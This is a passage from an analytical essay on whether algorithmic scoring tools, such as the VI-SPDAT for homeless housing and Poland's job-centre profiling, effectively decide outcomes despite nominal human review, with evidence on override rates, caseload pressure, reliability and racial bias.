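That comparison alone can't distinguish advice from decision, because good advice also changes results. We also need to hold the score fixed and change what the worker knows, comparing *D(s, w)* with *D(s, w′)*. The score is advice if changing either the score or the worker's opinion can alter the result, and it is the deciding step if changing the score alters the result but changing the worker's opinion almost never does.

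Researchers cannot observe the same applicant with two different scores, so they look for substitutes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) uses a fault that displayed miscalculated scores to child-welfare call workers. Researchers can also compare people just above a cut-off with people just below it, who should be alike in most other ways. A plain correlation between scores and placements is weaker evidence. Petry, Hsu and colleagues (2021) found that American communities appeared to follow the VI-SPDAT's score bands when they matched people to housing. But caseworkers who had never seen a score might also have sent the sickest people to supportive housing, which would produce much the same correlation.

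### Which test matters for which purpose

An auditor who wants to know whether a flaw in the tool changes who gets housed should start with the effect test. If the VI-SPDAT scores one group too low, that group loses places as a result only to the extent that scores affect who is housed. A policy that allows staff to correct the scores doesn't prevent that loss if they don't correct them.

A mistake in an applicant's record will be corrected only if someone is allowed to fix it, knows it is there and has time to act. *Don't blame me* (2026), which reports an experiment on responsibility for a drone crash, similarly ties what an overseer needs to the purpose of the oversight. An overseer who is there to prevent bad outcomes most needs to understand the situation and be able to change what happens. Both may matter less if the aim is only to improve performance. Agencies that defend a scoring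 tool by pointing to human discretion are usually promising to prevent bad outcomes, so they should have to show that staff have the authority, information and time to do so.

The same three tests apply when investigators consider whether a worker is to blame for a bad result. It would be unfair to blame someone who couldn't have changed the score or had no way to know it was wrong.

An agency deciding whether to keep human review should first check whether reviewers know anything relevant beyond the score. If they don't, they can only add inconsistency, and more time or wider powers won't help. Even so, Alur and colleagues warn against treating a failed test as a recommendation to automate, because there are other reasons to want a person to decide. For example, an applicant may want to explain herself to someone who can answer her.

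The effect test should carry the most weight in judging whether a score is advice or the deciding step, provided the comparison covers the worker's opinion as well as the score. Authority, information and capacity help to explain why the worker's opinion has so little influence in some places, but they can't establish that it has any.

### Why a low override rate proves little

Agencies often know what share of scores staff change. A low share does not prove that the score decides, because very different arrangements can produce it.

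Suppose an agency assesses 1,000 people for 60 places and gives the places to the 60 people with the highest scores. Staff change 30 scores, an override rate of 3%. The effect on who gets a place depends on whose scores they change.

| The 30 scores that staff change | Places that go to different people |
|---|---|
| 30 low scores, which rise but stay below the cut-off | 0 |
| 30 of the top 60, who change order but stay in the top 60 | 0 |
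| 15 people move up into the top 60, and 15 of the top 60 drop out | 15 |
| 30 people from below the cut-off move up into the top 60 | 30 |

At most 30 places can move, because each changed score can redirect at most one. The override rate is 3% in every row, but the original scores determine who gets all 60 places when none move, while staff handpick half of the people who get housed when 30 move.

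A high rate can be just as misleading. Staff could change 300 scores near the bottom of the list, or 30% of all scores, without changing who gets a place.

Few overrides may also mean that the tool is accurate. Suppose that 30 of one office's 1,000 scores are wrong, and staff review every case and correct all 30. At another office, 200 of 1,000 scores are wrong, but staff have time to catch only 30. Both offices report an override rate of 3%, and an outsider can't tell them apart without knowing how many scores needed changing. The overall rate also hides whose scores staff change. *Ghosting the Machine* reports that judges in Kentucky rejected a tool's lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

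An agency can get better evidence from its own files. To measure the effect of staff overrides, it can rebuild the list from the original scores and count how many places would have gone to other people. It can also have someone who hasn't seen the scores fully review a random sample of unchanged cases. The number of mistakes the reviewer finds shows whether overrides are rare because the tool is good or because staff have been letting errors through.

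### Hard cases

In some procedures people have a visible role but little to decide, while in others they decide a good deal but the score makes their choices hard to see. The same example of 1,000 applicants and 60 places helps show the difference.

If a coordinator refers people to providers from the top of a list sorted by score, and skips a name only when that person is ineligible or can't be found, her opinion of the applicants doesn't affect who is referred. The score decides, subject to those checks, even though people carry out every step.

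Suppose the coordinator does have real discretion and studies each of the top 80 files before choosing 60 people. The score is now closer to advice for those 80, but nothing has changed for the applicant in 400th place. Nobody opens her file or formally refuses her, and she keeps waiting only because of her score. *Is That Your Final Decision?*, an article on the European Union's rule about solely automated decisions, raises the possibility that a process with adequate human input in general can still be automated for some of the people in it.

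In other systems, the score determines who enters a pool, and staff choose from it. Los Angeles, which used to rank people who scored at least 8 on the VI-SPDAT by their score for permanent supportive housing, has moved toward this approach. According to Johnston and colleagues, it now treats the score as one condition of eligibility. Staff called matchers then consider information from the caseworker and the rules of each unit, some of which are reserved for veterans or people with HIV.

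How much the matchers decide depends on how many applicants pass the cut-off. If 300 of the 1,000 applicants pass, the cut-off has excluded 700 people, and the matchers choose which of the remaining 300 get the 60 places. If only 65 pass, the matchers choose only which five to turn away. Matchers in Los Angeles can also still see the scores, and if they always pick the highest scorer left in the pool, places again go in order of score.

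Ties at the cut-off matter most when scores are coarse. If a tool has only ten possible scores, many people will get the same one, and the places may run out partway through a group. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, call this group the cutoff category. In their model, everyone in it has an equal chance, which is the number of places left divided by the number of people in the group. Suppose there are 60 places, and 40 people score 10 and 80 people score 9. The 40 all get places, so each of the 80 has a 25% chance at the remaining 20. If a worker raises someone from below 9 to 10, only 19 places remain and that chance falls to just under 24%.

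The model assumes an equal chance for everyone in the tie to keep things simple, but a real agency has to break the tie somehow. It may use waiting time or a draw, in which case a second rule fills the remaining places. If a coordinator picks the 20 people herself, she decides a third of all the places without overriding any score. The score still determines the outcome for the 40 people above the tie and the 880 below it.

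Moon and Guha compare ranking with a weighted scheme in which each group gets a fixed share of the places. Suppose there are 60 places for 100 people in a high-priority group and 900 in a lower-priority one. Strict ranking gives all 60 places to the high-priority group, whose members each have a 60% chance, while everyone else has none. A 70:30 split gives 42 places to the high-priority group and 18 to the other, so their members' chances are 42% and 2%. Under the split, the score still greatly affects a person's odds, but everyone has some chance of a place.

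A worker can also control the answers that go into a score, even when the score decides the result. Policymakers in Los Angeles told Johnston and colleagues that answers can be "fluffed up" because clients may know a high score leads to housing and case managers want their clients housed. For the imagined applicant in the Pittsburgh shelter, two more answers would have been enough to reach the band for permanent supportive housing. An interviewer might have drawn them out through patient questioning, or ticked the boxes without hearing them. Neither would appear in the files as an override.

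Such a worker has no formal authority over the score, but she can influence it considerably by helping to determine the answers it is calculated from, even though she may not know exactly how many points each answer is worth. This influence is hard to supervise because it leaves no trace, and it favours applicants who happen to get a skilled or determined caseworker. An agency could look for it by randomly assigning similar applicants to interviewers and checking whether some interviewers regularly produce higher scores. A model that draws on administrative records, as the AHA does, mostly removes this influence, but it also mostly removes the chance to record what a trusted interviewer might have learned.

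In the remaining case, a worker reads the file, sees the score and signs, but has no power to change the result. Australian home-care assessors are in roughly this position over funding levels. The worker may have met the applicant and may have plenty of time, so a check of only her information and capacity would find no problem. But the score is the deciding step, because her opinion can't change the result. Her signature may also mislead applicants, who will reasonably assume that the person named on the letter could have decided otherwise. In the drone experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with the crash than participants who had one.

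A right to send the file back would give the worker some influence, because she could have wrong answers corrected and the score recalculated. She still couldn't act on anything the questionnaire doesn't cover, such as a daughter who provides most of the care and is about to move away.

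## Why overloaded staff come to treat the score as the answer

Many workers, unlike Australia's home-care assessors, are allowed to depart from a score but hardly ever do. There are four plausible explanations, and an agency that mistakes one for another is likely to choose the wrong remedy.

- Automation bias: the worker follows the tool even though other information available to her shows that it is wrong.
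- Reasonable deference: she follows it because it holds more data than she does, or weighs the data better than she could.
- Compulsion: she thinks the score is wrong, but a rule or a manager makes it costly to depart from it.
- Procedure: she never forms an opinion, because software has already sorted the queue and she sees only the names at the top.

The files show that the outcome matches the score, but not why staff followed it. A manager who concludes from them that staff trust the tool too much may send everyone on a course about automation bias. That won't help a clerk who already thinks the score is wrong but is afraid to say so.

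### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The best clue is what the worker privately thinks.

| Explanation | Her private opinion | What would make her depart more often |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The score is right, despite evidence against it | Having to decide before she sees the score |
| Reasonable deference | The score is probably better than her own guess | Learning more about the applicant, or learning that the tool is faulty |
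| Compulsion | The score is wrong | Less paperwork, or a manager who backs her |
| Procedure | None, since she hasn't looked at the case | Having the file put in front of her |

An agency could test whether staff follow the score because it persuades them or because they feel compelled to. It would ask them to write down a decision before the score appears, and promise that managers won't see it. Suppose staff disagree with the score in 150 of 1,000 cases but officially override it in only 10. The agency then asks them, again in confidence, about the other 140. If they still think the score is wrong in 100 of those, they followed it against their own judgement, which suggests they felt compelled to, while in the remaining 40 the score changed their minds.

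A worker who changes her mind to match the tool's score may be biased or sensible. Researchers can test this by planting errors, such as a low score for an applicant whose file contains a recent letter from a psychiatric ward. A worker who defers to the tool because of its data should stop when she can see that the data are wrong, while one with automation bias keeps deferring. The fault that showed miscalculated scores to American child-welfare call workers created a natural version of this test.

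Procedure is the easiest of the four to check, because a computer log can show how many files anyone opened.

### What a heavy caseload does

The coordinated-entry interview takes 20 to 30 minutes, according to a survey packet from the Los Angeles County Department of Public Health. Suppose a worker needs 30 minutes for each case and another 30 to override the score, because she has to collect documents and write down her reasons. With 14 cases in an eight-hour day, she has an hour left, enough for two overrides. With 15 cases she has time for one, and with 16 she has time for none, even though her opinion of the tool hasn't changed.

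When a worker overrides the score, the extra time this takes usually has to come out of that worker's own day. An agency can therefore discourage overrides without forbidding them by requiring a longer form.

Lack of time can also encourage automation bias, because a hurried worker is less likely to notice a letter that contradicts the score. It makes deferring to the score more reasonable too, because a caseworker who met the applicant 20 minutes ago knows little about her. High staff turnover puts many caseworkers in that position. When Johnston and colleagues asked Los Angeles policymakers about a possible AI matching tool, one said that people tend to follow guidelines "because they think they don't know all the history".

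A score may reflect information the worker lacks, depending on where its data come from. A Link worker has good reason to take an AHA score seriously, because it uses records she hasn't read. The VI-SPDAT scores answers the interviewer has already heard, so deferring to it makes sense only if its point system weighs those answers better than she would. Its poor record at predicting harm gives little reason to think it does.

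A worker who doubts a score also needs something to check it against. Policymakers told Johnston and colleagues that the Los Angeles homelessness database was "messy" and "inaccurate a lot of times", partly because case managers failed to update it. If the rest of the file is unreliable, the worker may default to the score, even though it is stored in the same database and may be no more reliable.

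Fear of blame gives staff another reason to follow the score. Suppose that when a worker disagrees with the score, she is right 60% of the time, so her clients would do better if she followed her own judgement. Her manager blames her for her own mistakes but not for the tool's. She therefore risks blame in 40% of these cases if she overrides the score, and in none if she follows it. Careful notes would protect her, but an overloaded worker has little time to write them.

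Staff with a long queue are also more tempted to sort clients by a fixed rule. A staff instruction for Santa Clara County, California, hosted by the software company Bitfocus (2025), tells interviewers to refer clients to the community queue if they score 4 or higher on the VI-SPDAT or are veterans. A non-veteran who scores 3 doesn't enter the queue at this step, so the staff who later fill vacancies have no reason to open her file. The instruction also tells interviewers not to share the numerical score, which makes it harder for her to notice a mistake.

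### Poland's three profiles

Clerks in Polish job centres were allowed to change a scoring tool's result but hardly ever did. The tool was a computer system that sorted unemployed people into three categories, called profiles. The government introduced it in 2014 when it reformed the public employment service, which ran job centres in almost 350 towns and cities. Before then, the law set out which groups could get which kinds of help. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, an academic article about the reform, argues that the new system moved those choices into an algorithm that unknown experts wrote and whose rules the authorities kept secret.

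The system used 24 pieces of information. Clerks collected eight at registration, including age, gender, disability and length of unemployment, and the rest in a computer-based interview. The interview questions sounded open-ended, but the clerk had to match each reply to a list, such as the 22 options for the main obstacle to returning to work. Each entry earned between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch, a publication on digital rights, and the total determined the person's profile.

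The profile then determined what kinds of help the person could apply for. The shares below come from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. The descriptions come from AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas.

| Profile | Share | Who was in it | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2% | Qualified people likely to find work soon | Some funds to start a business, or training vouchers |
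| II | 65% | People short of skills or education but considered promising | The widest range, and most of the money |
| III | 33% | People with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness, disability or addiction | Some in theory, little in practice |

People had most reason to dispute being assigned to the third profile. The government was directing its money towards those who seemed most likely to benefit, and a clerk's mistake could put someone among the one-third of unemployed people whom job centres had largely given up on.

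Officially, the computer-generated profile was advice that the clerk could accept or refuse. But the labour ministry also wanted job centres to make more standardised decisions, so a clerk who refused a profile was working against that aim. In early statistics, clerks overrode the profile in just under 1 in 100 cases. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

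Overrides this rare could have moved very few people out of the third profile. An office with 1,000 unemployed people would have placed about 330 of them there and made fewer than 10 overrides. Even if every override had moved someone out of the third profile, about 97% of the people in it would have stayed.

The evidence about the clerks' reasons is weaker than the evidence about how often they intervened. Niklas had also researched the scheme for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group that criticised it, and the foundation's report used statistics from 100 job centres and interviews with officials and unemployed people. The reasons are therefore probably the staff's own explanations, and a clerk who had simply trusted the computer might prefer to say she had been too busy.

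Other facts suggest that trust in the computer wasn't the main cause. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. The answers came from offices rather than individual clerks, and some may have been complaining about the extra interviews. Still, it is hard to believe that people who called the tool useless accepted 99% of its results because they trusted it. Reasonable deference isn't a good explanation either, because the computer's only information about the person was what the clerks had entered themselves.

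Compulsion better explains why staff rarely override the score. HIIG reports that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. Fear of supervisors can also discourage clerks from overriding the score, even if no supervisor ever punishes anyone, because each clerk sees that her colleagues don't take the risk.

Offices used the same tool under the same law, but in different ways. According to AlgorithmWatch, the computer's result was the final decision in many places, while elsewhere it was one part of a broader assessment. The national override rate doesn't show these differences. If one office in five overrode 4% of results and the others overrode none, the rate across offices of equal size would be 0.8%.

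Some clerks also adjusted the result to match what the unemployed person expected. A clerk who wanted someone in the second profile may not have needed an override, since she could choose a more helpful answer from the list of 22. Panoptykon made this easier by publishing the questions and scoring rules, which it had obtained partly through a court case. Some applicants then used this information to get the profile they wanted. The low override rate therefore understates people's influence on the results, though nobody knows by how much.

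Poland's Supreme Audit Office, which checks public spending, found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. The country's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the scheme in the Constitutional Court on a more formal ground, arguing that parliament should have set out in law which data the tool would use, whereas the government had decided this. The court agreed in 2018, and the government proposed an amendment to abolish profiling by December 2019. The court did not base its ruling on whether clerks were free in practice to disagree with the computer.

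### A queue in order of score in Los Angeles

Los Angeles began testing coordinated entry in 2010 in Skid Row, a district with many homeless people, and by 2014 had extended it to all eight of the county's service regions. The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority, the agency in charge, wanted a live list of homeless people and a way to match them to housing. It also needed a way to order the list, and the VI-SPDAT gave each person who took it a score. Its makers meant it for triage, but Los Angeles used scores of 8 and above to rank people for permanent supportive housing.

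The score was important but not an absolute barrier to entering a housing programme. *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* examined who entered programmes between July 2019 and June 2020. Among people who entered permanent supportive housing, 14% had no VI-SPDAT score, 5% had scored 7 or lower, and the other 81% were in the priority range. Rapid rehousing gave priority to people who scored 11 or lower, but 22% of its participants had no score and 19% had scored 12 or higher, so only 59% were in the priority range.

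These figures don't show whether staff kept to the order of scores within a range. A matcher who gave a flat to someone with a 9 ahead of someone with a 16 would still count as following the policy. The study also used each person's highest score on file, so a client who scored 6 at first and 9 in a second interview counts as having qualified for permanent supportive housing, even if the second interview took place because a caseworker disagreed with the first result.

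The same study cites research from other places where the VI-SPDAT had a different effect. In Travis County, Texas, scores were not associated with who was selected for housing. In San Diego County, people with moderate and high scores were more likely to establish eligibility for permanent housing, but veterans did so more often and faster whatever their score. If staff followed scores mainly because people generally tend to obey numbers, the tool's influence should have varied less from place to place. The differences suggest that local rules matter a great deal, although the studies also used different methods and measured different outcomes.

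Los Angeles providers didn't think highly of the tool. *Provider Perceptions of the CES Triage Tools* (Hill, Petering and colleagues, 2021) reports a summer 2020 survey of 45 providers from 18 agencies. Fewer than 10% thought the tool predicted any of the listed outcomes well, from death to success in housing, though 59% thought it did somewhat well at showing which type of housing suited a person. More than a quarter said staff's lack of trust in how it would affect their clients' housing options was a serious challenge. Answers about training included "Not much training" and "No training is offered."

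Hill and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that providers disagreed about the tool's purpose and that most saw it as a way to allocate people to housing. In the survey, providers chose which purpose would be most valuable "for you in the work that you do", and 53% picked showing which type of housing suits a person. A provider could know that the VI-SPDAT was meant to measure vulnerability and still want a tool that helped her place people.

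The percentages are rough because the survey went to people on a leadership list, fewer than half replied, and it took place during the pandemic. They still make automation bias an unlikely explanation for the queue as a whole. Staff who doubted the tool had to use it anyway because the priority rules depended on its score.

### Preparing clients for the interview

The Los Angeles researchers interviewed 20 providers and 10 clients in 2021. Many described assessment interviews held at the first meeting, before the client had reason to trust the person asking about trauma and drug use. One client said, "I don't think I was aware that it was an assessment." A provider worried that people who had just moved into a shelter might still be in shock and hold back details without realising it. Their scores could then be too low, and a later conversation would reveal why.

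Some staff dealt with this by planning another interview. One provider said that when her agency was discussing how to help a client "increase their housing score", she talked to the client a week or two in advance, explained what the questions would cover so that the client could prepare answers, and booked a separate appointment. She presented this mainly as a way to rebuild trust with people whom earlier programmes had let down.

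This could be good interviewing, coaching or both. A client who has had time to think may remember a hospital stay she left out the first time, and may also work out which answers earn points. The policymakers who spoke of "fluffed up" answers suspected that some staff went further. The Los Angeles study also cites researchers elsewhere who found poor agreement between repeated VI-SPDAT interviews of the same people. Those researchers suggested several causes, including poor training, clients giving answers they thought would sound acceptable, and staff misreporting scores to get clients housed, but they didn't establish which was responsible.

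Staff who work to raise a client's score clearly don't regard it as an accurate picture of the client. They disagree with the score but think it determines who gets housed. In such an office, training about automation bias would address the wrong problem, because the staff are already sceptical.

Preparing a client also takes time. A caseworker with 20 clients may manage a second appointment for each, while one with 60 may not. If only some clients' scores rise, those clients move ahead of people whose caseworkers were busier or more scrupulous. If every client's score rose by two points, the order of the queue would stay the same, though more people would pass the cut-off.

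### What Los Angeles changed

Los Angeles has changed the score from a ranking into a condition of eligibility and has adopted a revised questionnaire. The research team cut the tool from 35 questions to 19 and chose the questions and weights to predict what it called adverse events, such as jail, hospital stays, psychiatric holds and death. Clients and providers on an advisory board helped reword the questions.

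The team recommended that staff wait until after intake to give the new questionnaire, and that they first build some trust, find a private place, and ask whether the client would prefer a different interviewer. The new questionnaire is shorter, but following this advice may use up the time it saves. If workers have to see each client twice before scoring her, either they need smaller caseloads or clients will wait longer to join the list.

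The researchers also advised the region not to set a cut-off score below which a person becomes ineligible for housing, and to use other information when matching people to programmes. The region's current policy is only partly in line with this advice, because a score can still make someone ineligible.

In July 2024 the Homeless Services Authority took over matching for permanent supportive housing from the eight service regions, to streamline the process and make it more transparent. Central staff can apply the rules more evenly, but they work less closely with the caseworkers who have met the clients, so they depend more on a database that several policymakers distrust. Under pressure to fill units, they could start relying on the score again, even though the policy no longer ranks people by it.

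### What experiments have tested

Fieldwork can't easily show whether people follow a machine's advice because it comes from a machine. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three survey experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants had to judge teachers and received a prediction of the teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. The researchers told some that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

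In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction of a teacher's performance than an expert's. The second, with 904 participants, had the same result. It also varied the teachers' ethnic background, and participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The researchers call this selective adherence.

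The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and this time it found no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it because it had no comparable group of officials from before the scandal.

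These results are good evidence against the idea that officials give advice special weight because it comes from a computer, but weaker evidence that officials resist bad advice. If participants followed a mistaken algorithm and a mistaken expert equally often, the comparison would show no difference, even though they were still following the algorithm when other evidence contradicted it. In that case, replacing human advice with a tool would not add a new bias, but staff would still tend to follow mistaken advice.

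*‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that matched their own intuition, and explaining a recommendation had no effect on their trust. Some staff who appear to obey a score may therefore simply agree with it, as when a caseworker accepts a high score for a client she already considered the most urgent on her list. The same habit could make a tool less useful for correcting staff prejudices, since staff would reject the scores that contradicted them.

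Survey participants also don't face a full waiting room or a supervisor who will ask about the decision next month. They make one or two judgements about strangers, whereas a clerk may have stopped checking a tool after seeing it give sensible results several hundred times. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about compulsion or procedure, and they may miss habits that take months to form.

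Overload has been reported as a cause of deference to scores in Poland and raised as a concern in Los Angeles, but it wasn't tested in either place. The Dutch experiments didn't test it either. They varied the source of the advice, its fit with stereotypes or intuition, and the explanation that came with it, but not the number of cases. The claim that heavy caseloads make staff follow scores is credible mainly because more cases leave less time for each one, and staff give lack of time as a reason.

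Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning some workers fewer cases and comparing their decisions with those of colleagues. Counting overrides would be slow because they are so rare. If the usual rate is 1% and the heavier caseload halves it, researchers would need about 4,700 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. They would need far fewer cases if they planted errors and counted how many the workers caught. If workers with lighter caseloads caught 40% of the errors and busy workers caught 20%, about 80 planted errors in each group would be enough. The researchers would have to correct every planted error before it affected a real applicant.

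Researchers could have gathered rougher evidence in Poland without an experiment, since its hundreds of job centres used the same tool under the same law. Comparing how often staff in the same office overrode the tool in busy and quiet months would have reduced the influence of local management on the results, although people who lose their jobs in a busy month may also be easier or harder to classify.

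## Whether standardised scores treat different people alike

Lighter caseloads would give staff more time to check a score, but they wouldn't make one caseworker judge an applicant the way another does. Agencies adopted scoring tools partly for that reason. The case for a common score rests on four claims:

- People in like situations should get like results.
- When workers judge cases individually, an applicant's result depends partly on which worker she gets.
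- A common score removes that dependence.
- The score captures whatever makes two people's situations alike.

If all four are true, an agency that ranks people by score will treat like cases alike. Asking everyone the same questions isn't enough, because the answers may depend on the interviewer and the questions may miss what matters.

### Why consistency appeals

Hardly anyone objects to treating like cases alike, but the principle doesn't specify which differences count. Suppose two women with the same lung disease sleep in the same shelter, and one has a sister who would take her in. If neither gets a flat, the woman with the sister has better prospects. Scarcity limits the principle further, because when two people in identical situations compete for one flat, a fair agency can give them an equal chance of getting it but can't give it to both.

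A common questionnaire that underrates one group also spreads that mistake to every office that uses it, whereas the differing prejudices of individual caseworkers might partly cancel out. Defenders of the tools can reply that a uniform mistake is easier to find and correct. Researchers could measure the VI-SPDAT's racial gap in Los Angeles because more than 50,000 people had answered the same questions, which they could not have done with caseworkers' unrecorded hunches. But somebody has to check for the mistake, and the Los Angeles analysis, which used interviews from as early as 2015, came out only in 2023.

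Discretion plausibly makes results depend on the worker, though there is little direct evidence about housing staff. OrgCode says it designed the VI-SPDAT partly to stop caseworkers from avoiding the clients who are hardest to serve. *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* suggests that even an inaccurate VI-SPDAT may be better than no tool, because staff left to themselves might favour less vulnerable people. The research team didn't compare using the VI-SPDAT with using no tool.

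Disagreement between caseworkers isn't always unfair, since one may have learned something that another didn't. An agency could check by giving several caseworkers the same file and recorded interview, so that any disagreement would come from the caseworkers themselves rather than from differences in what they had found out.

### Whether another interviewer would get the same score

A standardised score removes the worker's influence only if the way she interviews doesn't change it. Researchers call this reliability, and they can test it by checking whether two interviewers give the same person the same score, and whether one person gets the same score when assessed twice.

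Brown, Cummings, Lyons and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)*, used the records of 1,495 people who took the VI-SPDAT between 2014 and 2016. They tested its reliability on subsamples and found problems in practical use. Results may legitimately differ between interviews if, for example, the person has gone into hospital in the meantime, but differences are harder to justify when two interviewers see the same person in the same week.

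Small errors matter most near a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 8, and a quarter of interviews produce a score one point too low and another quarter one point too high. A man whose score should be 8 would then miss the cut-off one time in four, and a man whose score should be 7 would reach it one time in four.

OrgCode has blamed such problems on communities that misused its tool. Better training might help, but a county can also use a score that doesn't depend on the interviewer. For example, two Link workers who run the AHA for the same person on the same day get the same number.

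Staff still have some influence over what happens next, so two people with the same score can get different results. *Algorithmic Impact Assessment of the predictive system for risk of homelessness* (Castillo, Martín Zamorano and colleagues, 2020) described how the county planned to use the AHA. One staff member compares the score with what the client has told her and decides whether to run the second questionnaire. Another works roughly from the top of the list, in whatever order she can manage. If a client misses three attempts at contact in a day, the next person gets priority for the vacancy and the first waits for another one.

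### Whether the score finds the people in danger

Even a perfectly reliable score could measure the wrong thing. Brown and colleagues also found no significant relationship between people's VI-SPDAT scores and whether they returned to homeless services, although the type of housing they got did predict returns. Cheng and colleagues report that Allegheny County found a similar result in its own data in 2018.

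A good reply to this evidence is that a score may look useless even though it correctly identifies people at risk, if high scorers get supportive housing and the housing works. Suppose high scorers have a 60% chance of returning to homelessness without housing and a 20% chance with it. If three-quarters of them get housing, 30% of them return overall. Low scorers who get no housing and have a 30% chance of returning would look equally risky. Consistent with this explanation, Petry and colleagues found that scores did predict returns among people whom staff had not referred to the programmes the tool recommended.

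The reply is weaker for Los Angeles, where the research team linked 71,747 VI-SPDAT interviews from July 2015 to October 2018 to two years of county records. Only 8% of those interviewed got permanent supportive housing within a year. Some others got rapid rehousing, but most were not in any housing programme that could have hidden the tool's accuracy.

The team took advice from service providers and people who had been homeless. It counted a person as having been vulnerable if any of several events happened within two years, including a county hospital or emergency visit, a psychiatric crisis, a jail booking or probation, a diagnosis of addiction, or death. The VI-SPDAT predicted this barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.54.

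It was fairly predictable who would end up in hospital or jail. A model using about 100 facts from the interviews and county records had an AUC of 0.83, so the VI-SPDAT's poor result wasn't due only to the difficulty of predicting these harms.

### Lower scores for Black applicants

A tool that misses many people in danger is more unfair if it misses some groups more often than others. Wilkey and colleagues (2019) compared scores in three American regions and found that white single adults scored higher than others and were more likely to get priority for permanent housing. Cronley studied one region and found that white women scored higher than Black women, although earlier research had found no racial difference in the risks that homeless women face. In Allegheny County, the average score before August 2020 was 7.5 for Black single adults and 8.4 for white single adults.

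A difference in average scores between racial groups doesn't prove bias. If white people tended to become homeless only after more serious illness, an accurate tool would give them higher scores. A better test is whether the tool had rated people who later came to harm as equally at risk, whatever their race.

The Los Angeles team did this with a measure called the generalized false negative rate. It converts each person's score into a predicted probability of harm, *p*, and averages *1 − p* over everyone who came to harm. Suppose two people later went to jail, and their scores had given them predicted risks of 60% and 30%. The rate for the pair is the average of 40% and 70%, or 55%. A higher rate means the tool predicted lower risks for the people who came to harm.

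In Los Angeles, the VI-SPDAT's rate was 54% for white people, 5.9 percentage points higher for Black people and 3.2 points higher for Latino people. Among people who later came to harm, Black people had therefore received lower scores, on average, than white people.

This is much stronger evidence of bias than a gap in average scores but, like the AHA, it misses harm that leaves no county record.

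In Allegheny County, such a bias reached the final decision. Before the AHA, standardisation worked in the sense that Black and white applicants with the same VI-SPDAT score were equally likely to get a service. But because Black applicants had lower scores, only 14.5% of their assessments led to a service, compared with 17.6% for white applicants. Cheng and colleagues later calculated the AHA scores these people would have had and found that, among those with a 9 or 10, white applicants had been served more often than Black applicants. The county had therefore not treated people with similar risks alike.

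In Los Angeles, by contrast, Black people made up 51% of those who got permanent supportive housing between January 2016 and October 2018, a larger share than among people who scored at least 8, 12 or 14 on the VI-SPDAT. Something other than the score must have raised their share, but the research team had no data on what it was.

### How managers responded

In spring 2022, two researchers interviewed 35 people, mainly directors of coordinated entry, from 28 homelessness systems across the United States. Most thought the VI-SPDAT was racially biased. Many were looking for a replacement or already had one.

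Their reasons varied in quality. One manager said Black clients in her county scored about a point lower than white clients. Others relied on what they had heard from national organisations, and some regions were planning to drop the tool without having seen a racial gap in their own data. A few managers defended the tool. One said his region's yearly analysis showed that housing programmes served people of colour at higher rates than white people.

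Managers had several theories about how the questions produced a gap, and some had already acted on them.

| Suspected problem | What at least one region did |
|---|---|
| People who avoid doctors earn fewer points for health | Gave the point to people with a history of declining care |
| Clients conceal a mental illness from an interviewer they don't trust | Let mental health providers supply case notes that could change the score |
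| The questions overlook discrimination | Asked about being refused housing, work or benefits because of a criminal or credit record |
| The questions don't suit the local population | Wrote new ones with people who had been homeless |

The first two remedies bring back some of the individual judgement that a common score was meant to remove, because someone has to decide whether a client's history of declining care is serious enough for a point. That may be worth it if the point corrects a larger error, but staff will need a common rule for awarding it.

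A higher score doesn't always help the client, though. In one manager's region, there was little permanent supportive housing, and rapid rehousing programmes preferred people who scored between 6 and 10. Indigenous applicants from villages tended to score above 10 and were left waiting. Correcting a score that was too low would have made their position worse, because the problem was the shortage of supportive housing and the programmes' preference for lower scores.

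The interviews are a good source of ideas about what goes wrong, but they can't show how common each response was. The researchers invited 74 regions, all in one national campaign that circulates advice among its members, and heard from fewer than half. Most interviewees were white, and some were guessing why Black clients might hold back an answer.

Regions have continued to write their own tools since then. In California, the Central Valley Health Policy Institute's *Fresno Madera Continuum of Care Coordinated Entry System Matching Assessment Tool Development* (2025) lists inequality in VI-SPDAT scores among the problems that led to one such project.

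### Los Angeles changes the weights

The Los Angeles team kept the interview but changed its scoring. It set aside 24,398 interviews for a final test and used the rest to choose new questions and weights.

| Scoring method | AUC |
|---|---|
| VI-SPDAT points | 0.54 |
| New weights chosen only for accuracy | 0.64 |
| New weights adjusted to reduce racial gaps | 0.60 |

Adjusting for race removed two-fifths of the accuracy the team had gained, but it narrowed the gap in missed harm from 5.9 points to 0.7 for Black people and from 3.2 points to 0.2 for Latino people. The adjusted version was still better than the VI-SPDAT at finding people in danger. Among the tenth of people with the highest scores, 57% later came to harm, compared with 49% under the VI-SPDAT.

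The computer needed only nine questions to do this. The team's community advisers thought nine were too few and asked the team to restore others, which brought the total to 19 with little effect on accuracy or fairness. Most answers that add points add one, but being held by law enforcement for more than 24 hours in the past six months adds five.

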